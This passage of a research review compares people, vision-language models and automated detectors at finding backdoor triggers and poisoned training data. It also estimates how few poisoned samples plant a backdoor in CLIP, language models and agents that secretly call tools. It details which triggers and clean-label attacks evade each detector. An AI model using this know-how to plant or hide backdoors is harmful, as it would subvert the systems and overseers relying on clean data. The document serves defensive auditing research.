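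Xu and colleagues tested PRISM on 17 datasets and 11 attacks, including Nguyen and Tran's warp, and report attack success rates below 1 per cent on CIFAR-10. The second model doesn't need to detect the warp or the patch, as long as it still recognises the object. This could make the approach useful against triggers that no reviewer can see, but it also means the results don't measure how well a model finds triggers. The approach only works if the second model can recognise the classes, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that general models do worse than the suspect classifier on specialised tasks. The second model would presumably have more difficulty recognising thousands of private individuals than distinguishing birds from aeroplanes.

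Repeating the TrueBiometric test with current models would be fairly cheap, because the original needed only 1,500 answers. A repeat should use at least 72 poisoned pictures for each kind of trigger, because with fewer, even a perfect score would leave the lower end of the 95 per cent interval below 95 per cent. It should also test the models on the same pictures with and without the list of artefacts in the prompt, and check whether each model's description matches the actual trigger.

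## Do people and vision-language models miss the same images?

People and vision-language models miss many of the same images, but far from all. The best evidence comes from *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), which compared 136 people with four models, image by image, on AI-generated photographs. No one appears to have done this for backdoor triggers. The closest study, on hidden logos, gives only averages, and both people and models missed nearly all the altered images.

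### The hidden logos

The main attack in *Silent Branding Attack* has no trigger. It works because an image generator learns to reproduce a logo that recurs in its training pictures, even though no caption mentions it. The researchers show the same effect with a toy. After training on pictures of the toy in various places, a generator added it to a campfire scene though nobody had asked for it.

The attack needs many altered pictures. When every training picture contained the logo, it appeared in 45.0 per cent of generated pictures for a collection from the image generator Midjourney and 39.7 per cent for a set of tarot cards. When a quarter of them contained it, the figures fell to 10.5 and 14.3 per cent. One variant does have a trigger, such as a common phrase in the prompt, and works with fewer altered pictures. In either case, someone checking the training data has to look at a picture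 and decide whether anyone has tampered with it, just as they would with a backdoor trigger.

In the accept/reject test, people judged 50 pictures one at a time, half of them altered, after a warning that an attacker might have manipulated some. They easily detected the logos in other batches, which the researchers had simply pasted on. They marked between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent of the pictures with blended logos as manipulated, and marked the originals at rates in the same range. On average, each person flagged less than one picture in 50, so most participants probably flagged none.

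GPT-4o also found the pasted logos. It rejected slightly more of the blended pictures than people did, but it rejected originals about as often as blended pictures, so, like people, it couldn't tell the two apart.

The researchers don't give the number of participants, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals for these rates. They also left out pictures in which the logo looked unrealistic, and in the Midjourney collection they favoured busy pictures, where a logo is harder to notice. An attacker who chose pictures less carefully would probably be easier to catch.

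The similarity scores barely reflect the difference between pasted and blended logos. On the Midjourney pictures, people easily detected pasted logos and almost never detected blended ones, yet the LPIPS scores were close, at 0.121 for pasted logos and 0.095 for blended ones. A blended logo follows the style of the picture and sits where a logo might plausibly be, which the scores largely fail to measure.

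People and GPT-4o did much better when they knew which logo to look for. In a separate check, they saw the logo alongside generated pictures in which an automatic detector had found it, and each agreed with the detector 85 per cent of the time. The check included no pictures without the logo, so the false-alarm rate is unknown, and the logo may be more prominent in generated pictures than in the training data. Still, the result suggests that reviewers in the main test missed the logo partly because they didn't know what to look for.

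### One picture or several

People had an advantage over GPT-4o in the main test. The same logo was in half of the 50 pictures they saw, so they could have noticed it repeating. GPT-4o judged each picture separately, so it couldn't compare them.

When the researchers gave GPT-4o several pictures, it could pick out the repeated logo. In one example, it saw the pictures one after another in the same conversation. It called the first few natural, then noticed an odd logo and recognised it in the pictures that followed. In another, the researchers joined four pictures into one, and GPT-4o often noticed the repetition but didn't catch every altered picture. These are illustrations, without a measured hit rate or false-alarm rate. They can't rule out that a model that has just found a logo might also start reporting it in clean pictures.

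Comparing pictures helps only if at least two in the group carry the mark. If a share π of the collection carries it, the probability of this in a random group of n pictures is

$$P_{\text{repeat}} = 1-(1-\pi)^n-n\pi(1-\pi)^{n-1}$$

If a quarter of the pictures were altered, 26 per cent of groups of four would contain the mark more than once. In tests by Tajalli and colleagues, a patch backdoor worked with only 0.3 per cent of pictures altered. At that rate, only about one group of four in 18,600 would contain a repeat, and a reviewer would need to compare about 560 pictures at once for an even chance of seeing the mark twice.

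Sorting by label can reduce that number. If all the poisoned pictures are in one of ten equally large classes, they make up 3 per cent of that class, and a reviewer needs to see about 56 pictures from it for an even chance of a repeat, still many more than the four in the example. The researchers note that long conversations with many pictures take a lot of computing, and they leave efficient group review to future work.

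### The same photographs for people and models

Tan and colleagues collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in everyday disputes, such as pictures of damaged goods, spoiled food and receipts. Six image generators each imitated every photograph, producing 1,200 images in all. Each participant judged ten real and ten generated images, and could answer "unsure". GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL, all released in late 2025, judged the whole collection.

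The table gives the percentage of images that people and models called synthetic, leaving out the "unsure" answers.

| Source of the image | People | Average of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0 | 97.6 |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1 | 86.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4 | 40.3 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5 | 14.8 |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0 | 19.8 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5 | 5.9 |
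| Real photographs | 35.8 | 0 |

The same generators were difficult for both people and models. The six generators are in the same order in both columns, except that GPT-Image-1.5 and Flux-2-Max swap places.

People were poor at detecting images from the hardest generator, but better than chance. They flagged 48.5 per cent of these images and 35.8 per cent of real photographs, which gives a d′ of about 0.3, where zero is chance. Tan and colleagues describe the 48.5 per cent as indistinguishable from chance, but that figure alone doesn't account for how often people flagged real photographs.

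The models rarely flagged these images because their threshold for doing so was very high, so their low hit rates understate how well they could distinguish generated images from real ones. Tan and colleagues combined each verdict with the model's stated confidence to rank the images by how synthetic they seemed. Gemini 3 Flash ranked a generated image above a real one 81 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for people. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.2 for the model and 0.7 for people.

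### How far the errors overlap

Tan and colleagues calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of reviewers, where 1 means both were right and wrong on exactly the same images and 0 means their errors were unrelated. The correlation was between 0.66 and 0.84 for pairs of models, and between 0.26 and 0.34 for people and any one model. They conclude that the errors of people and models are "largely uncorrelated".

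The majority of people and the majority of models were both wrong on 15.2 per cent of images. Only the human majority was right on another 18.8 per cent, and only the model majority on 10.4 per cent. Ignoring ties, the human majority was therefore wrong on about 45 per cent of the images that the model majority got wrong, but on only 16 per cent of those that the model majority got right.

The measured correlation between people and models may also be too low, because few people judged each generated image (1,308 usable answers for 1,200 of these images) and a single person's answer is partly luck. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025), which compares how people and models read charts, splits the people into two random halves and measures how well the halves agree. The models' error patterns matched people's far less closely than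 the two halves matched each other, so luck alone doesn't explain the difference, at least for charts. Tan and colleagues report no such comparison.

Other features of the test could make people's and models' errors look more different than they would in practice. People wrongly flagged over a third of the real photographs and the models flagged none, which lowers the correlation even if both notice the same flaws. People saw the images at no more than 450 pixels high and couldn't zoom in, whereas the models presumably received the full files.

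The agreement among models needs a similar correction. All four models missed the same 38.8 per cent of the generated images. Tan and colleagues compare this with the 9.9 per cent expected from independent models with the same average hit rate, a calculation that treats every image as equally difficult. If the calculation instead uses each model's hit rate for each generator, independent errors would lead all four to miss 29 per cent of the images. Much of the overlap therefore arises because all four models do poorly on images from the same generators.

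Different kinds of automated detector also share a set of difficult images. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) compares 24 detectors in three groups: purely visual detectors, language models specialised in image forensics, and general vision-language models. Of 600 AI-generated images, 96 were missed by at least three-quarters of the detectors in every group. About 42 would be expected if the groups' misses were unrelated. The benchmark covers only automated detectors, so it can't show how many of the 96 a person would have caught.

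### What each kind of reviewer overlooks

Nguyen and Tran state as fact that people tolerate small changes of shape, but their only experimental evidence is their own inspection test. The claim is plausible, because every change of camera angle alters the shapes in a photograph, and viewers are used to ignoring this.

Nguyen and Tran also write that machines are excellent at recognising small warps. Their evidence is a classifier they trained to respond to one particular warp and ignore others. On CIFAR-10, it gave the attacker's label to 99.55 per cent of images with that warp and correctly classified 93.55 per cent of images with other warps. This result doesn't show that a chat model would notice a warp it had never been trained on.

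People can also be too suspicious of ordinary wear. In the test by Tan and colleagues, participants called 51.3 per cent of real receipts synthetic, often because of creases, warped paper or uneven text. Gemini 3 Flash did best on real receipts, classifying 90 per cent correctly. Someone looking for a warp trigger in scanned documents might similarly mistake ordinary warping for a trigger.

People use everyday knowledge that the models seldom mention. One generated picture showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant judged it fake because nobody would serve burnt food that way, but all four models confidently called it real. GPT-5.1 cited the lighting, textures and small imperfections as signs that it was real. When GPT-5.1 judged an image to be real, 96 per cent of its explanations used stock phrases such as "no AI artifacts visible", compared with 14 per cent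 of people's.

These explanations may not reveal what led to a verdict, and Tan and colleagues used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort them. However, two other studies point to a similar conclusion. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports that people mention faulty perspective, odd lighting and errors of anatomy, and that explanations of what automatic detectors respond to are unlikely to match these cues. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) suggests that, when describing a scene, models sometimes rely on different parts of the picture than people do. If this carries over to triggers, people should be better than models at noticing objects that don't belong in a scene.

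The way a model processes a picture might also cause misses. Many vision-language models shrink large pictures, divide them into small squares, and turn each square into a list of numbers. These steps could lose a faint warp or tiny patch. But neither *Silent Branding Attack* nor the face test by Wahida and colleagues tested models on the same pictures at different sizes, so this explanation is still a guess for triggers.

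Stricter instructions may not help much. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) examines how reliably models find and report every item in a picture. Telling the three models tested only to avoid missing items, rather than to avoid both missing and inventing them, had no measurable effect on their results.

### What a team would gain

Suppose a person and a model review the same images, and the team flags everything that either of them flags. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are

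$$H_{\text{team}} = H_{\text{person}} + H_{\text{model}} - H_{\text{both}}, \qquad F_{\text{team}} = F_{\text{person}} + F_{\text{model}} - F_{\text{both}}$$

The last term in each formula is the share of images that both reviewers flag. The model therefore helps only by catching poisoned images the person misses, and it does harm whenever it flags clean images the person would have passed.

People in Nguyen and Tran's warp test had 61.4 per cent hits, 17.4 per cent false alarms and a d′ of 1.23. Suppose a person with those scores teams up with a model that has 30 per cent hits and 5 per cent false alarms, and the team flags an image whenever either of them does. If the two flag images independently, the team has 73 per cent hits, 21.5 per cent false alarms and a d′ of 1.40. If the person already catches everything the model catches, but their false alarms remain independent, the hit rate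 stays at 61.4 per cent and d′ falls to 1.08, which is worse than the person alone. Researchers would have to publish both reviewers' answers for every image to show which case is closer to the truth for triggers.

Adding the models that Tan and colleagues tested would cause few false alarms, because they flagged none of the 200 real photographs. Models that look for triggers may cause more. In the face test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each flagged more than a third of the clean celebrity photographs. *WildAIGC-Bench* also found that extra false alarms limited the benefit of combining detectors, even though Gemini, a general model, caught 45 of the 94 images that every visual detector missed.

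People caught about 55 per cent of the images that most models missed, but they also flagged 36 per cent of the real photographs. Flagging images at random at that rate would have caught 36 per cent of the missed images, so not all of the human catches were genuine detections. Acting on every human flag would also mean rejecting those real photographs.

When the two disagree, people's confidence is a useful guide. Participants who gave a confidence of 2 out of 7 were right about 30 per cent of the time, and those who gave 7 were right 82 per cent of the time. GPT-5.1's accuracy instead fell from 65 per cent at confidence 5 to 29 per cent at confidence 7, partly because six in seven images in the collection were synthetic and the models often confidently called them real. In a mostly clean dataset, the same confident verdicts would usually be right, but they would still be little help in finding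 the few altered images.

A second answer from the same model adds little. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, a model repeated 64 to 83 per cent of its errors when asked again to mark the items in a picture. Disagreement with a different model exposed 14 of GPT-6.1's 23 errors, while disagreement between two of its own answers exposed four. This was partly because the different model disagreed more often overall. When the researchers set aside the same share of items with each method, the different model exposed nine errors and the repeated answer six.

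A model's wrong answer can also mislead the person working with it. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), a study of how well people detect manipulated videos, cites earlier research in which combining human and model predictions improved accuracy, but misleading model output pushed people towards wrong decisions. Reviewers should therefore record their own answer before seeing the model's.

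## What do tuned models, caption checks and outlier scores add?

Researchers also use vision-language models to find poisoned data without asking them whether a picture looks tampered with. Some train CLIP on examples of known triggers, some check whether a picture fits its label, and others look for images that are unusually isolated in CLIP's internal representation. Label checks and searches for isolated images can catch a warp about as readily as a patch, because neither method depends on seeing the trigger. But clean-label poisoning gets past the label checks and is the hardest kind to detect by isolation.

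### Learned prompts

CLIP can detect backdoored images by scoring an image against two short texts, one ending in "clean" and one in "backdoored", and choosing the closer match. This barely works with ordinary words. Stein, Mahyari and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Adversarial Defense*, tried it with "a photo of" before each word. CLIP was right 50 to 54 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing would be right half the time, and 52 to 74 per cent on the German traffic signs.

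Stein and colleagues therefore replaced "a photo of" with three lists of 512 numbers, which they adjusted using clean images and images with known triggers. CLIP computes a vector I for the image and a vector T for each of the two texts. The detector's estimate that the image carries a trigger is then

$$P(\text{backdoored}) = \frac{e^{100\, I \cdot T_{\text{backdoored}}}}{e^{100\, I \cdot T_{\text{clean}}} + e^{100\, I \cdot T_{\text{backdoored}}}}$$

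Training changes the 1,536 numbers so that this estimate rises for triggered images and falls for clean ones. The rest of CLIP stays unchanged, so training takes little compute.

Stein and colleagues tested the detector on unfamiliar triggers by training it on five kinds of trigger and testing it on a sixth, then repeating this for each kind. Each test set contained every clean test image and a triggered copy of it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. It also includes the results of a later version from *Prompt-Conditioned Vision-Language Models for Detecting Unseen Backdoor Images*, by Stein, Mahyari and colleagues.

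| Held-out trigger | CIFAR-10, 2024 | CIFAR-10, later | Traffic signs, 2024 | Traffic signs, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended watermark | 96.1 | 98.4 | 94.9 | 98.5 |
| Square, varying by class | 96.4 | 98.6 | 95.7 | 97.4 |
| Faint noise | 93.9 | 88.4 | 94.4 | 74.2 |
| Faint change to a few pixels | 96.5 | 98.1 | 87.0 | 80.0 |
| Checkerboard in a corner | 75.5 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| Scattered altered pixels | 58.9 | 63.0 | 60.4 | 59.7 |
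| Average | 86.2 | 88.8 | 86.2 | 79.2 |

Three ordinary image classifiers that the team trained for the same task averaged only 57 to 64 per cent, so CLIP's broad training evidently helps. But the detector's weaknesses differ from people's. It did worse on the corner checkerboard than on faint noise, whereas the students tested by Liu and colleagues caught about nine in ten patches. It did worst on the scattered pixels, and Stein and colleagues suggest this is because such small changes hardly affect the overall features that CLIP extracts from an image.

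The training data always included a trigger similar to the held-out one, because the six kinds come from three families of attack, two from each. None of the six was a warp, a colour filter or a real object. Accuracy also fell on unfamiliar images, averaging 74 per cent when a detector trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on traffic signs and 75 per cent in the reverse case.

Accuracy alone doesn't give the false-alarm rate, but in a balanced test the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate equals twice the accuracy minus 100 per cent. That difference is only 18 percentage points for scattered pixels on CIFAR-10. If misses and false alarms are equally common, an average accuracy of 86 per cent means a false-alarm rate of 14 per cent.

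The later version adds a small network that shifts the three lists of numbers to suit each image, and it uses a version of CLIP that divides images into smaller squares. The new detector did better than the earlier one on CIFAR-10 but worse on traffic signs, where it lost 20 points on faint noise and 16 on the checkerboard. The average over both datasets fell from 86 to 84 per cent. Stein and colleagues changed several things at once, so the results don't show which change caused the losses. They compare the new detector with the three ordinary classifiers but not with their earlier one, which makes the decline easy to overlook.

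### Questions about the label

A label check needs no examples of triggers. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VDC*, use a chat model to decide whether a picture shows what its label claims. For the label "airplane", ChatGPT writes questions such as whether the object is designed for flying. InstructBLIP, a 2023 chat model that accepts images, answers them from the picture. It also answers two general questions, such as a request for a brief description, and ChatGPT judges whether those replies fit the label. The score is

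$$s = \frac{\text{answers that fit the label}}{\text{questions asked}}$$

and VDC discards any sample that scores below 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues tested six triggers on each of three datasets, with about 9 per cent of the images poisoned and relabelled. VDC's average hit rate was 99.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 (with a false-alarm rate of 2.8 per cent), 99.9 per cent on 100 ImageNet classes (1.6 per cent) and 98.7 per cent on ten dog breeds (4.1 per cent). When a classifier was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded 98.0 per cent of the time on average without cleaning and 1.6 per cent after VDC had cleaned the data.

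One of the six triggers was Nguyen and Tran's warp. VDC caught at least 98.9 per cent of the warped images in every dataset, far more than people did in Nguyen and Tran's test. VDC checks whether an image matches its label, so it can catch a warped frog with the label "airplane" without detecting the warp, because the image still looks like a frog. The people in the test had no wrong labels to help them, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether VDC sees the warp better than people do.

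A flag from VDC therefore means that the label looks wrong, which may have nothing to do with an attack. When Zhu and colleagues gave 40 per cent of images an incorrect label without adding any trigger, VDC flagged 92 to 99.6 per cent of those images. Removing them is useful for training, but an investigator looking for an attacker would have to sort through the ordinary labelling mistakes. Even if only 150 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images were poisoned and the rest were labelled correctly, VDC would flag about 1,370 clean images along with nearly all the poisoned ones.

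Clean-label poisoning gets past VDC's check because the answers fit the label as well as they would for an untouched picture. VDC's hit rate on these attacks should therefore be no higher than its false-alarm rate, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't suit them. A better chat model wouldn't help, since it would only confirm the correct label more reliably.

VDC also takes a fair amount of computation. For CIFAR-10, it asks six questions about each picture, so InstructBLIP has to generate 300,000 answers, and ChatGPT has to judge 100,000 of them.

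### Contrasting texts

A model in use receives pictures without labels, so Niu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BDetCLIP*, look instead for the effect of a trigger on a CLIP model that may contain a backdoor. GPT-4 first writes several descriptions of each class, covering features such as a goldfish's shape, colour and behaviour. It then writes a sentence unrelated to the class, which the researchers add to the class name to make a second text, such as "a photo of a goldfish" followed by a remark about a busy city street.

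The suspect CLIP model scores the picture against both texts for every class. The detection score adds up the differences:

$$\Omega(x) = \sum_{y} \left[\text{Sim}(x, d_y) - \text{Sim}(x, r_y)\right]$$

Here d_y is the average of the descriptions of class y, and r_y is the class name with the unrelated sentence. A clean picture's similarity scores change noticeably between the two texts because its vector reflects the picture's content. In a triggered picture, the trigger dominates the vector, so changing the text affects the scores less and Ω is lower. BDetCLIP flags any picture whose Ω is below a chosen threshold.

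Niu and colleagues report results as AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. On ImageNet, BDetCLIP averaged 0.95 to 0.98 for patches and overlays across three target classes. It did about as well when the attacker planted the backdoor with correctly captioned pictures, because it looks for the trigger's effect on the model. For a CLIP model trained from scratch on a smaller dataset, the AUROC for this kind of backdoor was 0.90.

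Under the bell-curve model used for d′, a detector with an AUROC of 0.96 would flag roughly 18 per cent of clean pictures to catch 95 per cent of triggered ones. The result also depends on the unrelated sentences. In one comparison, raising their maximum length from 10 to 30 words cut the AUROC for an overlay from 0.89 to 0.64.

Attackers can also design a trigger to fit CLIP's representation better. BDetCLIP scored only 0.69 against BadCLIP, a 2023 attack of this kind. STRIP, an older detector that did very badly in most of the other tests, scored 0.79. BDetCLIP's score rose to 0.91 after a repair procedure partly retrained the model, although the attack still succeeded 90 per cent of the time.

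In *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*, Song and colleagues (2026) extend this idea by paraphrasing the text that the suspect model chooses for a picture. A clean picture matches the meaning of the paraphrases, so it should stay close to a region they define, while a triggered picture matches the chosen text only superficially and should lie further away. They report that this detects triggered pictures much better than earlier methods.

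A second model can also expose a mismatch. In *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025) compare the objects that a suspect CLIP model lists for a picture with those that a separate model can locate in it. If a trigger makes CLIP list an umbrella and the other model can't find one, the method flags the picture. They report detection rates of 87 to 90 per cent on sets of 500 and 1,000 triggered pictures. Judging the method also requires knowing how often it flags clean pictures.

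### Isolated images

Outlier detection requires neither correct labels nor known triggers. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, first train a CLIP model on the suspect data itself. They used CC3M, a collection of web images with captions, of which they could still download 2.3 million pairs. They then draw random batches of 2,048 pairs and measure how isolated each image is in the model's representation. One of their scores is the simplified local outlier factor:

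$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here d_k(q) is the distance from image q to its kth nearest neighbour, N_k(q) is the set of its k nearest neighbours, and k is usually 16. An image in a typical position scores about 1. An image scores 2 if its sixteenth neighbour is twice as far away as its neighbours' own sixteenth neighbours are.

Poisoned images stand out because CLIP learns the trigger as a strong feature and places the images that carry it in a separate region. If 0.01 per cent of the collection is poisoned, a random batch contains 0.2 poisoned images on average, so the nearest neighbours of a poisoned image are almost always distant clean images. The score still worked with 5 per cent of the images poisoned. At 10 per cent, when about 200 images in each batch carried the trigger, the AUROC fell to 0.63, but using 256 neighbours instead of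 16 restored it to nearly 1.

The next table shows each attack's success rate and the percentage of clean images the score flagged at a threshold that caught 95 per cent of poisoned ones. Huang and colleagues trained CLIP with two image encoders, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and poisoned between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the data.

| Trigger | Attack success, ResNet-50 | False alarms | Attack success, transformer | False alarms |
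|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0 | 0.25 | 99.8 | 22.9 |
| Overlay | 75.9 | 0.03 | 95.8 | 62.7 |
| Stripes | 67.3 | 0.04 | 82.9 | 13.0 |
| Warp | 83.8 | 0.30 | 12.2 | 22.1 |
| Colour filter | 78.7 | 0.27 | 41.4 | 12.8 |
| Patch with correct captions | 95.0 | 11.2 | 19.0 | 79.1 |

With ResNet-50, the warp and the colour filter were almost as easy to detect as the patch, although people often miss both when they have no original image to compare. Clean-label poisoning was much harder to detect. Huang and colleagues don't explain why this was true of their score, but one likely reason is that a clean-label image already matches its caption, so CLIP can match the two with less reliance on the trigger and keeps the image closer to others with the same content.

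The transformer results are much worse, partly because of the choice of score. Scoring by the plain distance to the sixteenth neighbour gave false-alarm rates of 0.07 to 6.2 per cent for the first five triggers, but 84 per cent for the patch with correct captions. Huang and colleagues recommend cleaning the data with ResNet-50, whatever model the defender plans to train on it.

Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag many clean images. A patch attack with 0.01 per cent poisoning puts about 230 poisoned images into the collection. Using ResNet-50 to catch 95 per cent of them would also flag nearly 6,000 clean ones.

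Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by discarding the most isolated 10 per cent of the data without checking any of it. In their tests, they selected that 10 per cent with a close variant of the score, then retrained CLIP on the rest. Attack success fell from 100 per cent to zero for the patch, from 83.8 to 0.5 per cent for the warp and from 78.7 to 9.6 per cent for the colour filter. For the patch with correct captions, it fell from 95 per cent to zero, although this removal probably left more than 80 of about 1,600 poisoned samples in the data. Accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures fell by no more than one percentage point in any test.

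### The birthday cakes in CC3M

Huang and colleagues also ranked the images in CC3M without poisoning it, and looked at the most isolated ones. Some were placeholders for pictures that websites had taken down, still paired with their old captions. Others were similar pictures that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These appeared 798 times, about 0.03 per cent of the data and more than the 0.01 per cent that is enough for a patch attack.

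The researchers suspected that CLIP models had learned the cake picture as a trigger by accident. To test this, they searched for a pattern that makes a model match any picture to the cake caption, using their own CLIP model and a public one from the OpenCLIP project that was trained on CC12M, a larger collection. When they added the resulting patterns to ImageNet pictures, the two models chose the caption 92.4 and 98.9 per cent of the time, respectively.

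A strong enough search might find such a pattern for any caption, so Huang and colleagues repeated the search twice with a caption about a great white shark. Those patterns worked only 45.4 and 13.1 per cent of the time. But the cake search started from one of the cake pictures, while the shark searches started from random values. A pattern that still resembles a birthday cake might match the cake caption because of that resemblance rather than a backdoor. Starting the shark searches from a picture of a shark would have been a fairer comparison. The cakes are a plausible case of a natural backdoor, but the experiment doesn't prove that they are one.

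Either way, a reviewer who sees one of these pictures has no reason to object, because it shows a birthday cake and the caption describes it. VDC would presumably pass it for the same reason. Only the repetition is strange, and a person is unlikely to notice it in a collection of millions until a score puts the copies near the top of a list.

### Needs, costs and false alarms

The next table compares the four main methods. The false-alarm rates come from different datasets and triggers, so only large differences are meaningful.

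| Method | What it needs | Cost | False alarms | Clean-label poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompts | Images with related triggers | Brief training, then one pass through CLIP per image | About 14%, if both errors are equally common | Doesn't use labels, but not tested |
| VDC | A label for every image | Six to eight questions per image | 1.6 to 4.1% | Misses it |
| BDetCLIP | The suspect CLIP model and a list of classes | About 3 minutes for 50,000 images | Roughly 18% at 95% hits, estimated from AUROC | AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99 |
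| Isolation score | A CLIP model trained on the suspect data | 15 minutes for 2.3 million images, after training | 0.03 to 0.3% at 95% hits for most triggers, with ResNet-50 | 11% false alarms at 95% hits, with ResNet-50 |

Computing the isolation score takes 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, not counting the roughly 100 GPU-hours needed to train the CLIP model. A developer who plans to train such a model anyway may accept this, but someone checking a small dataset for an ordinary classifier may not. VDC needs no training, but at eight questions per image, a dataset the size of CC3M would require more than 18 million answers.

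The methods also apply at different stages. VDC needs labels, so it can check only training data. Huang and colleagues also use the isolation score to clean training data, whereas BDetCLIP screens pictures submitted to a finished model. Learned prompts work at either stage. False alarms matter little when a developer can drop a tenth of a web collection without harming the model, but a system that screens uploads at BDetCLIP's estimated false-alarm rate would block nearly one in five legitimate pictures.

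## What can inspection contribute to an audit of training data?

Inspecting training data item by item is a poor way to search for a backdoor, because a few hundred poisoned samples among millions can be enough to create one. Reviewers would flag thousands of clean items for every poisoned one, and people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Inspection works better once software has narrowed the collection, and when reviewers can compare items and see their labels, answers and sources.

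### How few poisoned samples are enough?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this question, by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave most of the larger models proportionally more text. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

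For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, roughly one document in 620,000 was poisoned. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models on smaller datasets, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

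The figure of 250 doesn't apply to every backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German, and did not test whether these survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a more complicated behaviour, in which an AI agent secretly calls a software tool. In 161 training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. Here too, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

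The numbers are similar for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) poisoned 300 of 3 million captioned images, or one in 10,000, and the backdoor worked about half the time. With only three poisoned images, they made the model misclassify one particular picture, without any trigger, in 40 per cent of attempts.

The next table shows how many randomly chosen items someone must inspect for a 95 per cent chance that at least one is poisoned. It includes the 150 pictures that Tajalli and colleagues poisoned in CIFAR-10.

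| Collection | Poisoned items | Share | Items to look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent training examples (*SilentCall*) | About 1,000 of 4,200 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 50,000 | 1 in 333 | 1,000 |
| Captioned web images (Carlini and Terzis) | 300 of 3 million | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Text for a 13-billion-parameter model (Souly and colleagues) | 250 of about 155 million | 1 in 620,000 | 1.9 million |

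If an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned samples, the random sample an auditor needs grows in proportion to the size of the collection. A small fine-tuning set is therefore much better suited to inspection than a web-scale collection. A team could read all 4,200 agent examples in a few days.

An attacker could also afford to poison one image in 10,000. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that someone could poison this share of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of the 400 million web images it lists, for about 60 dollars. But NIST (2025), the US standards institute, writes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that poisoning is difficult to carry out in practice. The cases it documents are a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all of which kept learning from what the public sent them. An auditor therefore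 has to allow for a collection containing hundreds of poisoned samples or none.

### What would a reviewer find?

Reviewers can look at a poisoned image without noticing that it is poisoned. In Nguyen and Tran's warp test, they had a hit rate of 61.4 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 17.4 per cent. If a reviewer with those rates checked 10,000 images, of which 100 were poisoned, she would flag about 61 poisoned images and 1,723 clean ones, a precision of 3.4 per cent. If only one of the 10,000 were poisoned, her precision would be about 0.04 per cent.

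Even with a more obvious trigger, most of a reviewer's flags would be wrong if few images were poisoned. With the patch, the same test gave a hit rate of 91.3 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 6.1 per cent. At those rates, precision would be 13 per cent if one image in 100 were poisoned, and 0.15 per cent if one in 10,000 were. For half of the flags to be right at one in 10,000, a reviewer with the same hit rate could wrongly flag no more than about nine clean images in 100,000.

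A more cautious reviewer would flag fewer clean images but miss nearly all the warped ones. Under the bell-curve model behind d′, a reviewer with the same sensitivity who wrongly flagged only one clean image in 1,000 would catch 3 per cent of the warped images. If one image in 10,000 were poisoned, still only 0.3 per cent of the images she flagged would be poisoned.

The hit rate also affects how large a random sample has to be. For prevalence π and hit rate H, the number of items needed for a 95 per cent chance of flagging at least one poisoned item is

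$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\pi H)} \approx \frac{3}{\pi H}$$

At a poisoning rate of one in 10,000, this comes to about 49,000 images for the warp, compared with 30,000 for a reviewer who never misses. At the pace of the students tested by Liu and colleagues, inspecting 49,000 images would take about 45 hours, and the reviewer would also flag about 8,500 clean images. Someone would have to check all the flagged images to confirm that one was poisoned.

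The same formula shows that an audit that finds no warped images is weak evidence that a collection is clean. Suppose the reviewer looks at 10,000 random images from a collection of 3 million, and a perfect follow-up check clears every image she flagged. The collection could still contain up to about 1,460 warped images (0.05 per cent), nearly five times as many as Carlini and Terzis used.

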